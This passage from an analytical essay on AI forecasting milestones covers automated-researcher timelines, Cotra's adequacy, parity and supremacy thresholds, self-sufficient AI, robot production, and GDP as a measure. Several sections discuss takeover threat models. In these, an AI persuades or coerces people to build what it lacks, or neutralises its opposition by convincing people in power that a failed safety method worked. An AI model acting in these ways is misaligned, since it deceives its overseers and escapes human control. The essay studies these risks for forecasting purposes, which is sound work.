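Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Model counts a system as a superhuman AI researcher only if it is also an automated coder, so anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has to expect an automated coder by then too. That is a large shift from April, when Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder alone was mid-2028.

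The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone would bring the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate, which is about what we get by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of reaching 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%.

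Making programmers 1.7 times faster would speed up AI progress by much less than 1.7 times, because research also needs ideas and computing power for experiments. If the estimated 1.7-times speed-up in AI progress is right, AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's staff by far more than that.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to tell exactly how much. Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings but is less comfortable with them in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR showed that *training* compute wasn't responsible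 for the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out compute for experiments, which he thinks is a likely driver. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks people should have made much of this update months earlier.

METR's report also says that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If we treat this as coding uplift and put it into Kokotajlo's August formula, the automated coder is four months away, in March 2027. If the true uplift in November was still 2, it is 21 months away, in August 2028. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews and isn't limited to coding, so it probably shouldn't go into the formula unadjusted.

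## AI research and AI production without people

A company that no longer needed its programmers might still need its researchers, and it would still need the people who make its chips and run its power stations. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, proposes milestones that cover the work of all these people. Cotra asks what would happen to a sector's output if everyone in it vanished and the machines stayed.

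In every major sector, output would fall to zero, and this has been true throughout history. A combine harvester doesn't harvest anything by itself. Cotra names three thresholds that a sector could pass as its machines improve:

- adequacy, when the machines alone produce anything at all
- parity, when removing the machines would cut output more than removing the people
- supremacy, when removing the people would *raise* output

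Let $B$ be the output of people and AI together, $P$ the output of people alone and $A$ the output of AI alone. Adequacy means $A>0$, parity means $A>P$ and supremacy means $A>B$.

A sector can rely heavily on machines and still be far from adequacy. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people. Her example of supremacy is chess. A person can draw against a computer by letting another computer choose every move, but paying for the person reduces the number of games won per dollar. Supremacy only makes sense for a fixed budget, because adding people who cost nothing and could sit idle would never reduce output.

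She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them, the equipment in those factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. That gives six milestones. The text of her post, which she published in April 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes their timing as follows:

| | AI research | AI production |
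|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | In the next couple of years (about 2028) | After research supremacy |
| Parity | Another couple of years (about 2030) | Later, as AI and robots spread |
| Supremacy | Within another year (about 2031) | Last of all |

The years in brackets come from adding up her intervals, so they are rough. She said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

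She expects the step from parity to supremacy to be short because she thinks AI companies at parity will effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The AI they develop should learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and make chips. After that, she expects progress in AI production to depend mainly on installing the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Someone could accept all her forecasts in the research column and still reject this last step.

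### The thresholds in a brickworks

Here is an invented country's brick industry, with output in millions of bricks a year and the same budget in every column.

| Year | People and AI | People alone | AI alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI | Passed by this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 40% | none |
| 3 | 120 | 60 | 3 | 97.5% | 50% | adequacy |
| 6 | 200 | 60 | 70 | 65% | 70% | parity |
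| 8 | 400 | 60 | 320 | 20% | 85% | less than 25% slower |
| 10 | 1,000 | 60 | 1,050 | 5% gain | 94% | supremacy |

The entry for year 8 uses a definition that Cotra gave earlier in 2026. She counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and still have its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold pretty arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity.

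That order holds in the brickworks, but it isn't guaranteed. Her definition requires $A > 0.75B$, while parity requires $A > P$. If AI increases people's output by less than a third, $P$ is more than $0.75B$, and parity is harder to reach. She is probably right about the order in AI research, because Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, which would put $P$ at roughly 59% of $B$.

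Parity can be a surprisingly weak standard. If people without machines could produce only 5% of a farm's usual harvest, machines that could produce 6% alone would have reached parity, even though removing the people would still destroy 94% of the harvest. The more AI helps people, the less it has to do alone to reach parity. (The automated coder from the AI Futures Project is roughly parity confined to coding.)

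The brickworks example also assumes that people could always make 60 million bricks without AI. If they forgot how, $P$ would fall and the industry could reach parity without any improvement in the AI. A forecaster should therefore say whether people get time to relearn their old methods.

### Can a definition triple the wait?

Cotra claims that for someone whose timeline is a few years, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast. She must mean the wait, since doubling a calendar date makes no sense. If one milestone is $W$ years away and a stricter one follows after a lag of $L$ years, the wait grows by a factor of

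$$\frac{W+L}{W} = 1 + \frac{L}{W}$$

By her rough estimates, research adequacy was two years away, parity four and supremacy five, so the wait for parity or supremacy was 2 or 2.5 times as long as the wait for adequacy. For someone who expected adequacy in 20 years, the same three-year lag to supremacy would lengthen the wait by only 15%.

Her claim holds, mostly as a matter of arithmetic, because a lag of two or three years is enough to make definitions matter in a short forecast. But people with long timelines often expect long lags too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the expected wait for all occupations was almost four times the wait for all tasks. Definitions can therefore matter just as much for long forecasts.

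Two forecasts for the end of 2028 can seem to disagree. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a chance of 60% or more that AI research will need no human involvement by then, which he describes as a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Redwood Research gives a bit below 30% for full automation of AI research and development by the same date, up from around 15%.

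Clark's wording sets no minimum speed, so a system that took ten years to build its successor would seem to qualify. That makes his milestone closer to adequacy, while "full automation" sounds closer to Cotra's 25% definition. One person could consistently give both probabilities. Cotra's intervals similarly imply better than even odds of adequacy by the end of 2028 but worse than even odds of parity by then. Clark and Redwood Research probably also disagree about AI, but we would need each to forecast the other's milestone to know how much.

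### Nobody would run the experiment

It would be hard to tell when AI research had reached adequacy, because, as Cotra points out, no company would hand its research to AI when the AI could only just keep it going. In the brickworks, that would mean giving up 97.5% of output just to find out whether AI could run it.

Even Howard's clairvoyant would struggle to judge adequacy, because it depends on what *would* happen if people left, and they don't leave. The judgment also depends on how long we wait. In April, Cotra thought AI agents left to themselves would probably get stuck and research would halt within weeks. But she also thought tens of thousands of them, writing huge amounts of terrible code, might advance the field a little over several years. The same agents might therefore count as inadequate under a one-month rule but adequate under a ten-year rule.

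One reason to take the second possibility seriously is how badly Cotra (2026) underestimated AI's software abilities, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, her median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. By March, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

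She also thinks that very long tasks may not be as difficult as their length suggests. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but they nearly always split a project that takes years. If most long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that could *consistently* complete 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide the work, and others would carry it out and keep records.

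Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Research may be harder to divide up than ordinary software projects, because the results of one experiment often change which experiment to do next.

A company could run a smaller version of the experiment by giving a group of agents a fixed amount of computing power, forbidding human help for three months, and seeing whether they improve a small model. Success would be good evidence of adequacy on a small scale. Failure would be weaker evidence of inadequacy, because the agents might have needed more time or computing power.

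Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are a poor substitute for measuring adequacy, because they compare $B$ with $P$, whereas adequacy depends only on $A$. Tractors, for example, multiplied farm output, but farms still couldn't run without people. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated therefore helps us judge how high the bar for parity is, but not whether the AI could do anything useful without the staff.

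Supremacy would be easier to observe than the earlier thresholds, because a company that could make faster progress without its researchers would have a reason to remove them. No company has an incentive to test the earlier thresholds, even though they would give the most warning.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell how far AI research has been automated. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the automation to happen gradually and almost entirely behind closed doors. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence about it depends almost completely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. *AGI is not a milestone* similarly argues that the arrival of AGI would not be obvious, unlike that of the atomic bomb, where an explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded.

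### If every human died

Three months before the six milestones appeared, Cotra proposed a single milestone for the physical side. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a hypothetical population of AI systems with the chips, power supply and robots they need. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

This is close to adequacy in AI production, but the word "indefinitely" makes it harder to meet. A chip factory that ran for a month on stored silicon would have some output, but the AI population would still die out. As Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence, the systems would have to repair their power plants and buildings to stay switched on. They might make some more copies by running more efficiently on their existing chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the chips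 and build somewhere to put them. They would also need to replace resources that ran out and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI partly because "AGI" has become so vague that, in early 2026, people were arguing over whether Claude Opus 4.5 qualified. She thought it didn't, since it couldn't manage a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. Many people who believe we already have AGI would find it absurd that AI could survive without us within five years, and she wants a milestone that exposes that disagreement.

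Her other reason is her professional interest in whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency is a natural precondition for *deliberate* extinction by AI that wants to survive. But AI that wasn't self-sufficient might still kill everyone if it miscalculated or didn't care about surviving. Cotra also says that AI could control the world while still depending on people for physical work, and could persuade or force them to build what it lacked. Safety measures introduced only once AI was self-sufficient would come too late in these cases.

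The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose AI could run every power plant through robots, but people still did the work. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks to delay this by at most a couple of years. She thinks the forecast should reveal when someone expects a much longer delay, because that is a real disagreement with her about the future.

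A milestone that requires deployment seems right for forecasting takeover risk, because that risk depends on whether the robots exist. But if the forecast date passes without the milestone being met, it is harder to tell whether the AI wasn't good enough or companies didn't install it. Forecasting separate dates for the capability and for self-sufficiency would avoid this problem.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten (by early 2036). She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether it exists, because a few people will still do odd jobs throughout the industry and it won't be clear how replaceable they are.

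### Lee's objection about robots

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in *Asterisk* magazine, is a debate about these odds between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee gives less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

This disagreement is much sharper than the one behind the olympiad bet. If self-sufficient AI exists in ten years, the likelihood ratio will favour Cotra by a factor of more than 5, compared with 2 for Yudkowsky there. If it doesn't, the ratio will favour Lee by at least 1.8. But Cotra and Lee would have to wait a decade for the result, and they might still argue about whether self-sufficient AI existed.

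Lee has reported on robots for years and thinks physical technology always takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but they are still not everywhere. Self-driving taxis now work, but Waymo will still need years to build enough of them.

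Lee thinks self-sufficient AI would need humanoid robots, and that today's fall far short. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Human bodies can also work for decades and heal their own cuts, while a robot with a worn elbow motor has to go back to the factory. Once a really good prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

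Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thinks the main reason they aren't very useful is that their "brains" are bad, as was true of self-driving cars. If better AI could make the existing bodies useful, forecasters could reasonably extrapolate their production, as people do for solar panels.

Suppose companies make 10,000 robots this year and double production every year. How long they take to build enough depends on how many robots AI needs and how long each one lasts:

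| Working robots needed | Robots never wear out | Robots last one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | year 7 | year 14 |
| 10 million | year 10 | year 17 |
| 100 million | year 14 | year 20 |
| 1 billion | year 17 | year 24 |

Cotra's ten years are enough if only 10 million durable robots are needed. Reaching Lee's 100 million would take only four years longer. Using robots that last a week, rather than durable ones, adds six or seven years, about as much as needing a hundred times as many robots. The right-hand column is too pessimistic because it is based on replacing the whole robot when one breaks, while a mechanic might replace only a motor, but it still supports Lee's emphasis on repairs.

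Both columns assume that the doubling continues. Epoch AI thinks the current growth is probably anomalous, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. It still counts the trend as some evidence, because humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage.

Cotra also thinks AI might not need humanoids, because very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Cotra expects systems far more intelligent than people to discover radically new technology quickly. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks a new kind of technology might take decades. Their disagreement here is much more about the speed of discovery than about robots.

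### Tacit knowledge and the last 1% of the work

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the workers' heads. For example, somebody in Taiwan knows which settings one particular machine needs.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work is profitable. She also replies that AI may become good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her ten-year forecast depends on companies automating physical work and software at the same time. If they concentrate on software for most of the decade, Lee's example becomes a much more serious problem for her forecast.

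Lee also doubts that chip factories have much incentive to remove their remaining workers. He expects that they have already automated most routine tasks, and he doubts they would run much faster without people. Cotra answers that the benefit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that a shortage of trained staff hampers attempts to make chips in America. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that transferring the experts' knowledge is the hard part.

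His better argument is that companies don't need to eliminate people completely. A cheap specialised machine may do 99% of a job while a person carries the parts to it, which makes good business sense but isn't self-sufficient.

If automation removed 99% of the labour needed to make each chip, the industry could make 100 times as many chips before it needed as many workers as it has today. Until then, it would have little reason to automate the last 1%. If chip production grew more than a hundredfold, people could become the bottleneck again, and companies would have the motive Cotra expects to automate the remaining work. Lee's point is therefore stronger for the next few years than for a world in which AI production has already grown enormously.

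Lee and Cotra come closest to agreeing on a weaker milestone, in which people with cameras and earpieces do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He estimates it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be physically present at each site, such as a mine in Chile. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

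She wants someone to count how many people the current AI population depends on, and to track that number over time. She guesses it is tens of millions today. If it fell to a few thousand, AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. Unlike self-sufficiency, this number could fall visibly for years before reaching zero. Researchers could check much of it by studying chip factories and power plants.

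Cotra and Lee would both also watch for better robotic hands and rising production of humanoids. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. Cotra would count any automation of AI production as progress, including specialised machines. Lee wouldn't count specialised machines, because he expects them to keep needing people for the last 1% of the work.

### Milestones that companies declare for themselves

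AI companies have chosen easier milestones and announced when they reached them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that, by the company's own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

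An AI intern that needs direction could be very useful even if AI produced nothing without people. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. This weakens the case that AI research has reached adequacy, because Cotra's argument about dividing up long projects assumes that agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks alone.

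Later that month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate who led what. The percentages could be wrong if the models misjudge their own contribution, and they could exaggerate the increase if newer models rate that contribution more generously. Naam also complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

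Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much research would continue without people. Research might stop entirely if the other 74% included choosing which experiments to run. The growth is still striking. A logistic curve through the two figures, which is about the simplest way to extrapolate a share, would pass 90% by February 2027. But two points are very little to fit a curve to, and at 90% the company could still be in the position Lee describes, where people do a small but essential part of the work.

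Epoch AI offers an outside alternative, a list of more than sixty AI research and development tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch's raters have no model to sell, but they built the list from published work and brainstorming, so they may miss things that a company's employees see every day. Readers can use the list to find the tasks still rated 0, which are the most likely to stop research if people left.

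Announcements can also be hard to judge against someone else's criteria. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gave a 43% chance that one lab's announcement would satisfy a strict automation milestone. Much of the doubt was about whether the system would count as "autonomous".

Companies have a different incentive when a milestone belongs to a safety policy, because reaching it can oblige them to take precautions. In the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google reports that the model has reached neither of the company's two thresholds for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027. Yet *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".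 RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Brin's remark and the model card can both be accurate, because his phrase has no stated threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the policy and METR's investigation. Her judgement is useful because it comes from outside the company, although she works for METR.

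## Faster economic growth as the milestone

Economic growth is appealing as a milestone largely because national statistics offices, rather than AI companies, would determine whether it had been reached. To confirm that the world economy was growing by 30% a year, for example, they would have to find that growth in their figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Two of the best-known definitions in AI forecasting depend on economic growth.

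### The definitions and their growth rates

Ajeya Cotra has defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes both definitions and argues against relying on economic growth for either purpose. Economists also discuss "explosive growth", which usually means about 30% a year.

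An economy that doubles every $T$ years has an annual growth rate of

$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1$$

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the world economy's recent rate |
| 9% | 8 years | Kokotajlo's example of a noticeable acceleration |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's four-year doubling, if growth is steady |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth, or ten times the recent rate |
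| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's one-year doubling |

Cotra's definition mentions growth, but it is a capability milestone. Software could qualify even if the economy were growing at 3% because hardly anyone had installed it yet. Kokotajlo thinks her definition is much better than waiting for the first year in which world output doubles. But a clairvoyant couldn't tell from published statistics whether the milestone had been reached, because she would need to know how fast the economy would have grown if everyone had adopted the software.

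Christiano's milestone depends on actual output. Growth can be uneven during his four-year doubling. Suppose the economy grows by 3%, 10%, 25% and 50% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output rises by a factor of 2.12 in the first four years, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though the economy went from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling in five years. If the first four rates were 3%, 3%, 10% and 40%, output would rise by a factor of only 1.63 before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. If output never grows nearly this fast, the test doesn't classify the takeoff as slow or fast.

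### Could people lose control before growth accelerates?

Kokotajlo cares about AI timelines mainly because of the risk that AI takes over. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a takeover. That could be the day someone deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier. People would probably lose their influence gradually.

Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and the acceleration in growth, each after a lag:

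$$T_{\text{no return}} = T_{\text{takeover ability}} + L_{\text{takeover}}$$

$$T_{\text{growth}} = T_{\text{economic ability}} + L_{\text{economic}}$$

The two dates would be close together only if both abilities appeared at about the same time and had similar lags, or if the differences cancelled out. Kokotajlo sees no good reason to expect this, and he gives several reasons why growth could come later.

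AI might learn the skills for politics or war before it learned the skills to do most people's jobs. It might also be too expensive to replace workers, since new abilities tend to appear first in systems that cost a lot to run, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Growth also takes time, because companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

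Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could win without conquering anything, by neutralising its opposition, which in 2020 he thought was a tiny group of researchers. If its developers' safety method had failed, the AI would only have to convince people in power that the method had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Or a company that dismissed the risk could win the argument using AI that had no goals of its own. AI persuasion tools might also damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve the problem.

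In other scenarios, useful technology exists but hasn't raised economic growth. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves. AI might speed up research so much that, by the time one generation of inventions had raised growth, several better generations existed, including one that could take over quickly. If all the important skills arrived together, a takeover could come before growth rose. It may also be easier to cause a catastrophe than to make the world economy grow faster. Kokotajlo thought dozens of actors could already cause a catastrophe but none could speed up world growth.

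Many scenarios help his case only if some of them are reasonably likely. One could also list many scenarios in which growth comes first, such as one where AI does office work cheaply but is very bad at politics. His argument therefore supports a large gap between the dates much better than it supports a particular order. In the original post he called it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come first, and in a review a year later he wrote that it probably would.

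He also describes two futures in which he thinks Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In one, AI improves gradually, with plenty of smaller accidents to learn from, and everyone is alarmed. But deployment takes years, so economic growth jumps from 3% to 300%, and the takeoff counts as fast. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to change the economy much at first. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow.

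Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by whether there are warnings, whether people understand the risk, how varied the AI systems are, how many projects are near the frontier, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are closer to what he wants to know, but he admits that they lack precise resolution criteria, so two forecasters could easily disagree about whether they had been met.

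### The case for growth, and a quarrel about 1700

Kokotajlo reports in his review that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies. They could deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. If he is right, $L_{\text{economic}}$ is short, and people who worry about takeover would have faster growth as a warning.

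Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, offered evidence for a longer lag. Economists have found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly reorganisation, which can lower output at first. AI may spread faster than steam did, but firms would still have to reorganise.

Kokotajlo also cites the history of European empires. By 1700, they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for the rest of the world to stop them. World economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. If AI takeoff resembles a faster industrial revolution, as Christiano has suggested, conquest could again come before faster growth.

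A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The British population had been growing by 0.14% a year. At that rate, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas common estimates for the world are closer to 50 times. The commenter scaled this down to a modern takeoff, in which American output might double in 15 years and then again in 7, with the world becoming visibly strange during the second doubling. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported a disconnect less strongly than he had thought, and agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth.

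Growth is also much harder to train for than a test, an advantage that this exchange leaves out. A company can train a model on tasks that resemble a famous test, as AI companies may have done for the mathematical olympiad, but GDP includes surgery, haircuts, steel and anything else that people pay for. It also includes uses of AI that no forecaster thought of. A few years of 20% growth would therefore be strong evidence that AI is good at more than tests.

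Economic growth is hard to inflate as a measure, but it can still miss powerful AI. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that governments may keep AI out of housing and medicine, so there could be very strong AI tools without everyone getting rich. Yudkowsky expected something similar in his discussion with Christiano. Ordinary growth is therefore only weak evidence against powerful AI.

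Kokotajlo had heard people argue that, because progress is usually gradual, anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should give almost the same chance to 8% growth by 2025. If so, ordinary growth in 2025 would be strong evidence against transformative AI by 2032. World economic growth in 2025 was far below 8%, but on his view this is only weak evidence about 2032, because growth could still be near normal shortly before it accelerates.

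### Prices, quantities and string quartets

All of this assumes that if AI made people vastly more productive, GDP would show it. Real GDP is a measure of output that removes the effect of inflation. To calculate its growth, statisticians average how fast the quantity of each good is growing, giving more weight to goods on which people spend more. If good $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of spending and its quantity grows at rate $g_i$, then

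$$g_{\text{GDP}} = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

A hypothetical economy produces only written reports and visits from carers. It starts with 100 of each, at one dollar apiece. Each year after that, AI doubles the number of reports and their price falls by three-quarters, while the number of visits grows by 1% and their price stays the same.

| Year | Reports sold | Price of a report | Reports' share of last year's spending | Growth at last year's prices | Growth at starting prices |
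|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 25 cents | 50% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 6.3 cents | 33% | 33.8% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 800 | 1.6 cents | 20% | 20.5% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.1 cents | 5.7% | 6.6% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.0001 cents | 0.2% | 1.2% | 99.8% |

By year 10, people have about a thousand times as many reports as at the start, and the number is still doubling every year. Measured growth is only 1.2%, because reports have become so cheap that people spend very little on them. Using the starting prices would put growth at almost 100%, but it would value the hundred-thousandth report as highly as the hundredth.

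Many statistics offices use something like the lower figure. They update the prices regularly and link the annual growth rates together, which is called chain-weighting. (They often average two years' prices instead of using only last year's, which would change the exact figures.) A comment on *What do GDP growth curves really mean* quotes a 1995 article on why the US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted chain-weighting. When the bureau used prices from one fixed year, its growth estimates depended heavily on which year it chose, and the steep fall in computer prices had made this problem urgent.

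Economists have long known that slowly improving services can hold back measured growth, an effect they call Baumol's cost disease. The calculation depends only on growth rates and spending, so it would be the same if robots made care visits instead of people. Complete automation therefore would not necessarily remove the effect, though people usually assume it would because they think of the services as needing human workers.

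Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows how new goods could slow GDP growth even if every existing good were automated. In his example, an economy produces only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Food production keeps growing at the same rate, but people value additional food less and less, so they spend a growing share of their money on quartets. The number of quartets grows by only 1% a year, so GDP growth gradually falls from 5% towards 1%. Real GDP ends up lower than it would have been without quartets, even though everyone is better off.

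If the quartets are then taken away, people have only food again, and as much of it as if quartets had never existed, but measured GDP is lower than it would have been in that case. Measured GDP therefore depends on the path the economy took as well as on what people can now buy. Trammell notes that this problem would disappear if everyone had the same preferences and rich people divided their spending in the same proportions as poor people, which they don't.

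His complaint would apply even if every price and quantity were perfectly accurate. Statisticians also fail to count free software and home cooking, but that is a separate problem that better surveys could fix.

Trammell accepts that richer countries and richer decades have higher GDP per person, which is why most of us think of GDP as a good guide to prosperity. But he denies that we can use these correlations to tell which of two possible futures would be better. Suppose each new good grows more slowly than all the earlier ones, so that an economy with $n$ goods eventually grows by $5/n$ percent a year. A future with ten goods would be better than one with two, but it would eventually grow by 0.5% a year instead of 2.5%. Within either future, GDP would still rise as people got richer.

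Trammell admits that semiconductors are fairly new and have grown faster than many old goods. But new goods could still grow slowly in general. If researchers have to divide their effort among more goods, each may improve more slowly. Producers also get better at making something by making a lot of it, which is hard while a product is new and expensive. These reasons show that weak measured growth after full automation is possible, but not that it is likely. Trammell thinks general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

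### Machines that build machines

The main argument for explosive growth is that AI and robots could become workers. At present, a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon runs out of people to operate them. If machines could do that work too, doubling the machines would double output, and people could invest some of the extra output in yet more machines. In the simplest model of such an economy,

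$$g = s\,a - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that people invest, $a$ is how much the machines produce in a year relative to their own value, and $\delta$ is the share of machines that wear out each year. With $s = 0.25$, $a = 1/3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, growth is 3.3% a year. For 30% growth with the same investment and wear, the machines would have to produce 1.4 times their own value every year. So even with full automation, reaching 30% growth requires machines that are much cheaper or more productive, unless people invest a far larger share of output.

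AI could speed up economic growth by doing research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate" by producing more of itself and "self-improve" by producing new knowledge. It concludes that sufficiently advanced AI would probably allow both, speeding up growth and lowering workers' share of income.

History gives some support for growth changing this much. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that a naive extrapolation of the long-run trend implies massive increases in growth over the coming century, although growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind that trend. Kokotajlo mentions a model by David Roodman whose median projection has world output reaching infinity in 2047, though physical limits would intervene long before then. Kokotajlo also objects to using such a curve to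 predict when AI will arrive, because if AI causes the acceleration, this is like extrapolating the world's temperature to predict how much coal people will burn.

The opposing argument is that automation leaves bottlenecks. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the slowest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output. In their model, growth accelerates very slowly, even when rapidly improving machines do most tasks.

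A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks with productivity $m$, people do the other 10% with productivity $h$, and both start at 1. If the tasks are poor substitutes, output might be

$$Y = \left(\frac{0.9}{m} + \frac{0.1}{h}\right)^{-1}$$

Making the machines ten times as productive raises output about fivefold, and even infinitely productive machines would raise it only tenfold, the same limit that applies to programmers who still do a tenth of their work by hand. If all the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, $h$ might rise to 10, and the limit would then be a hundredfold.

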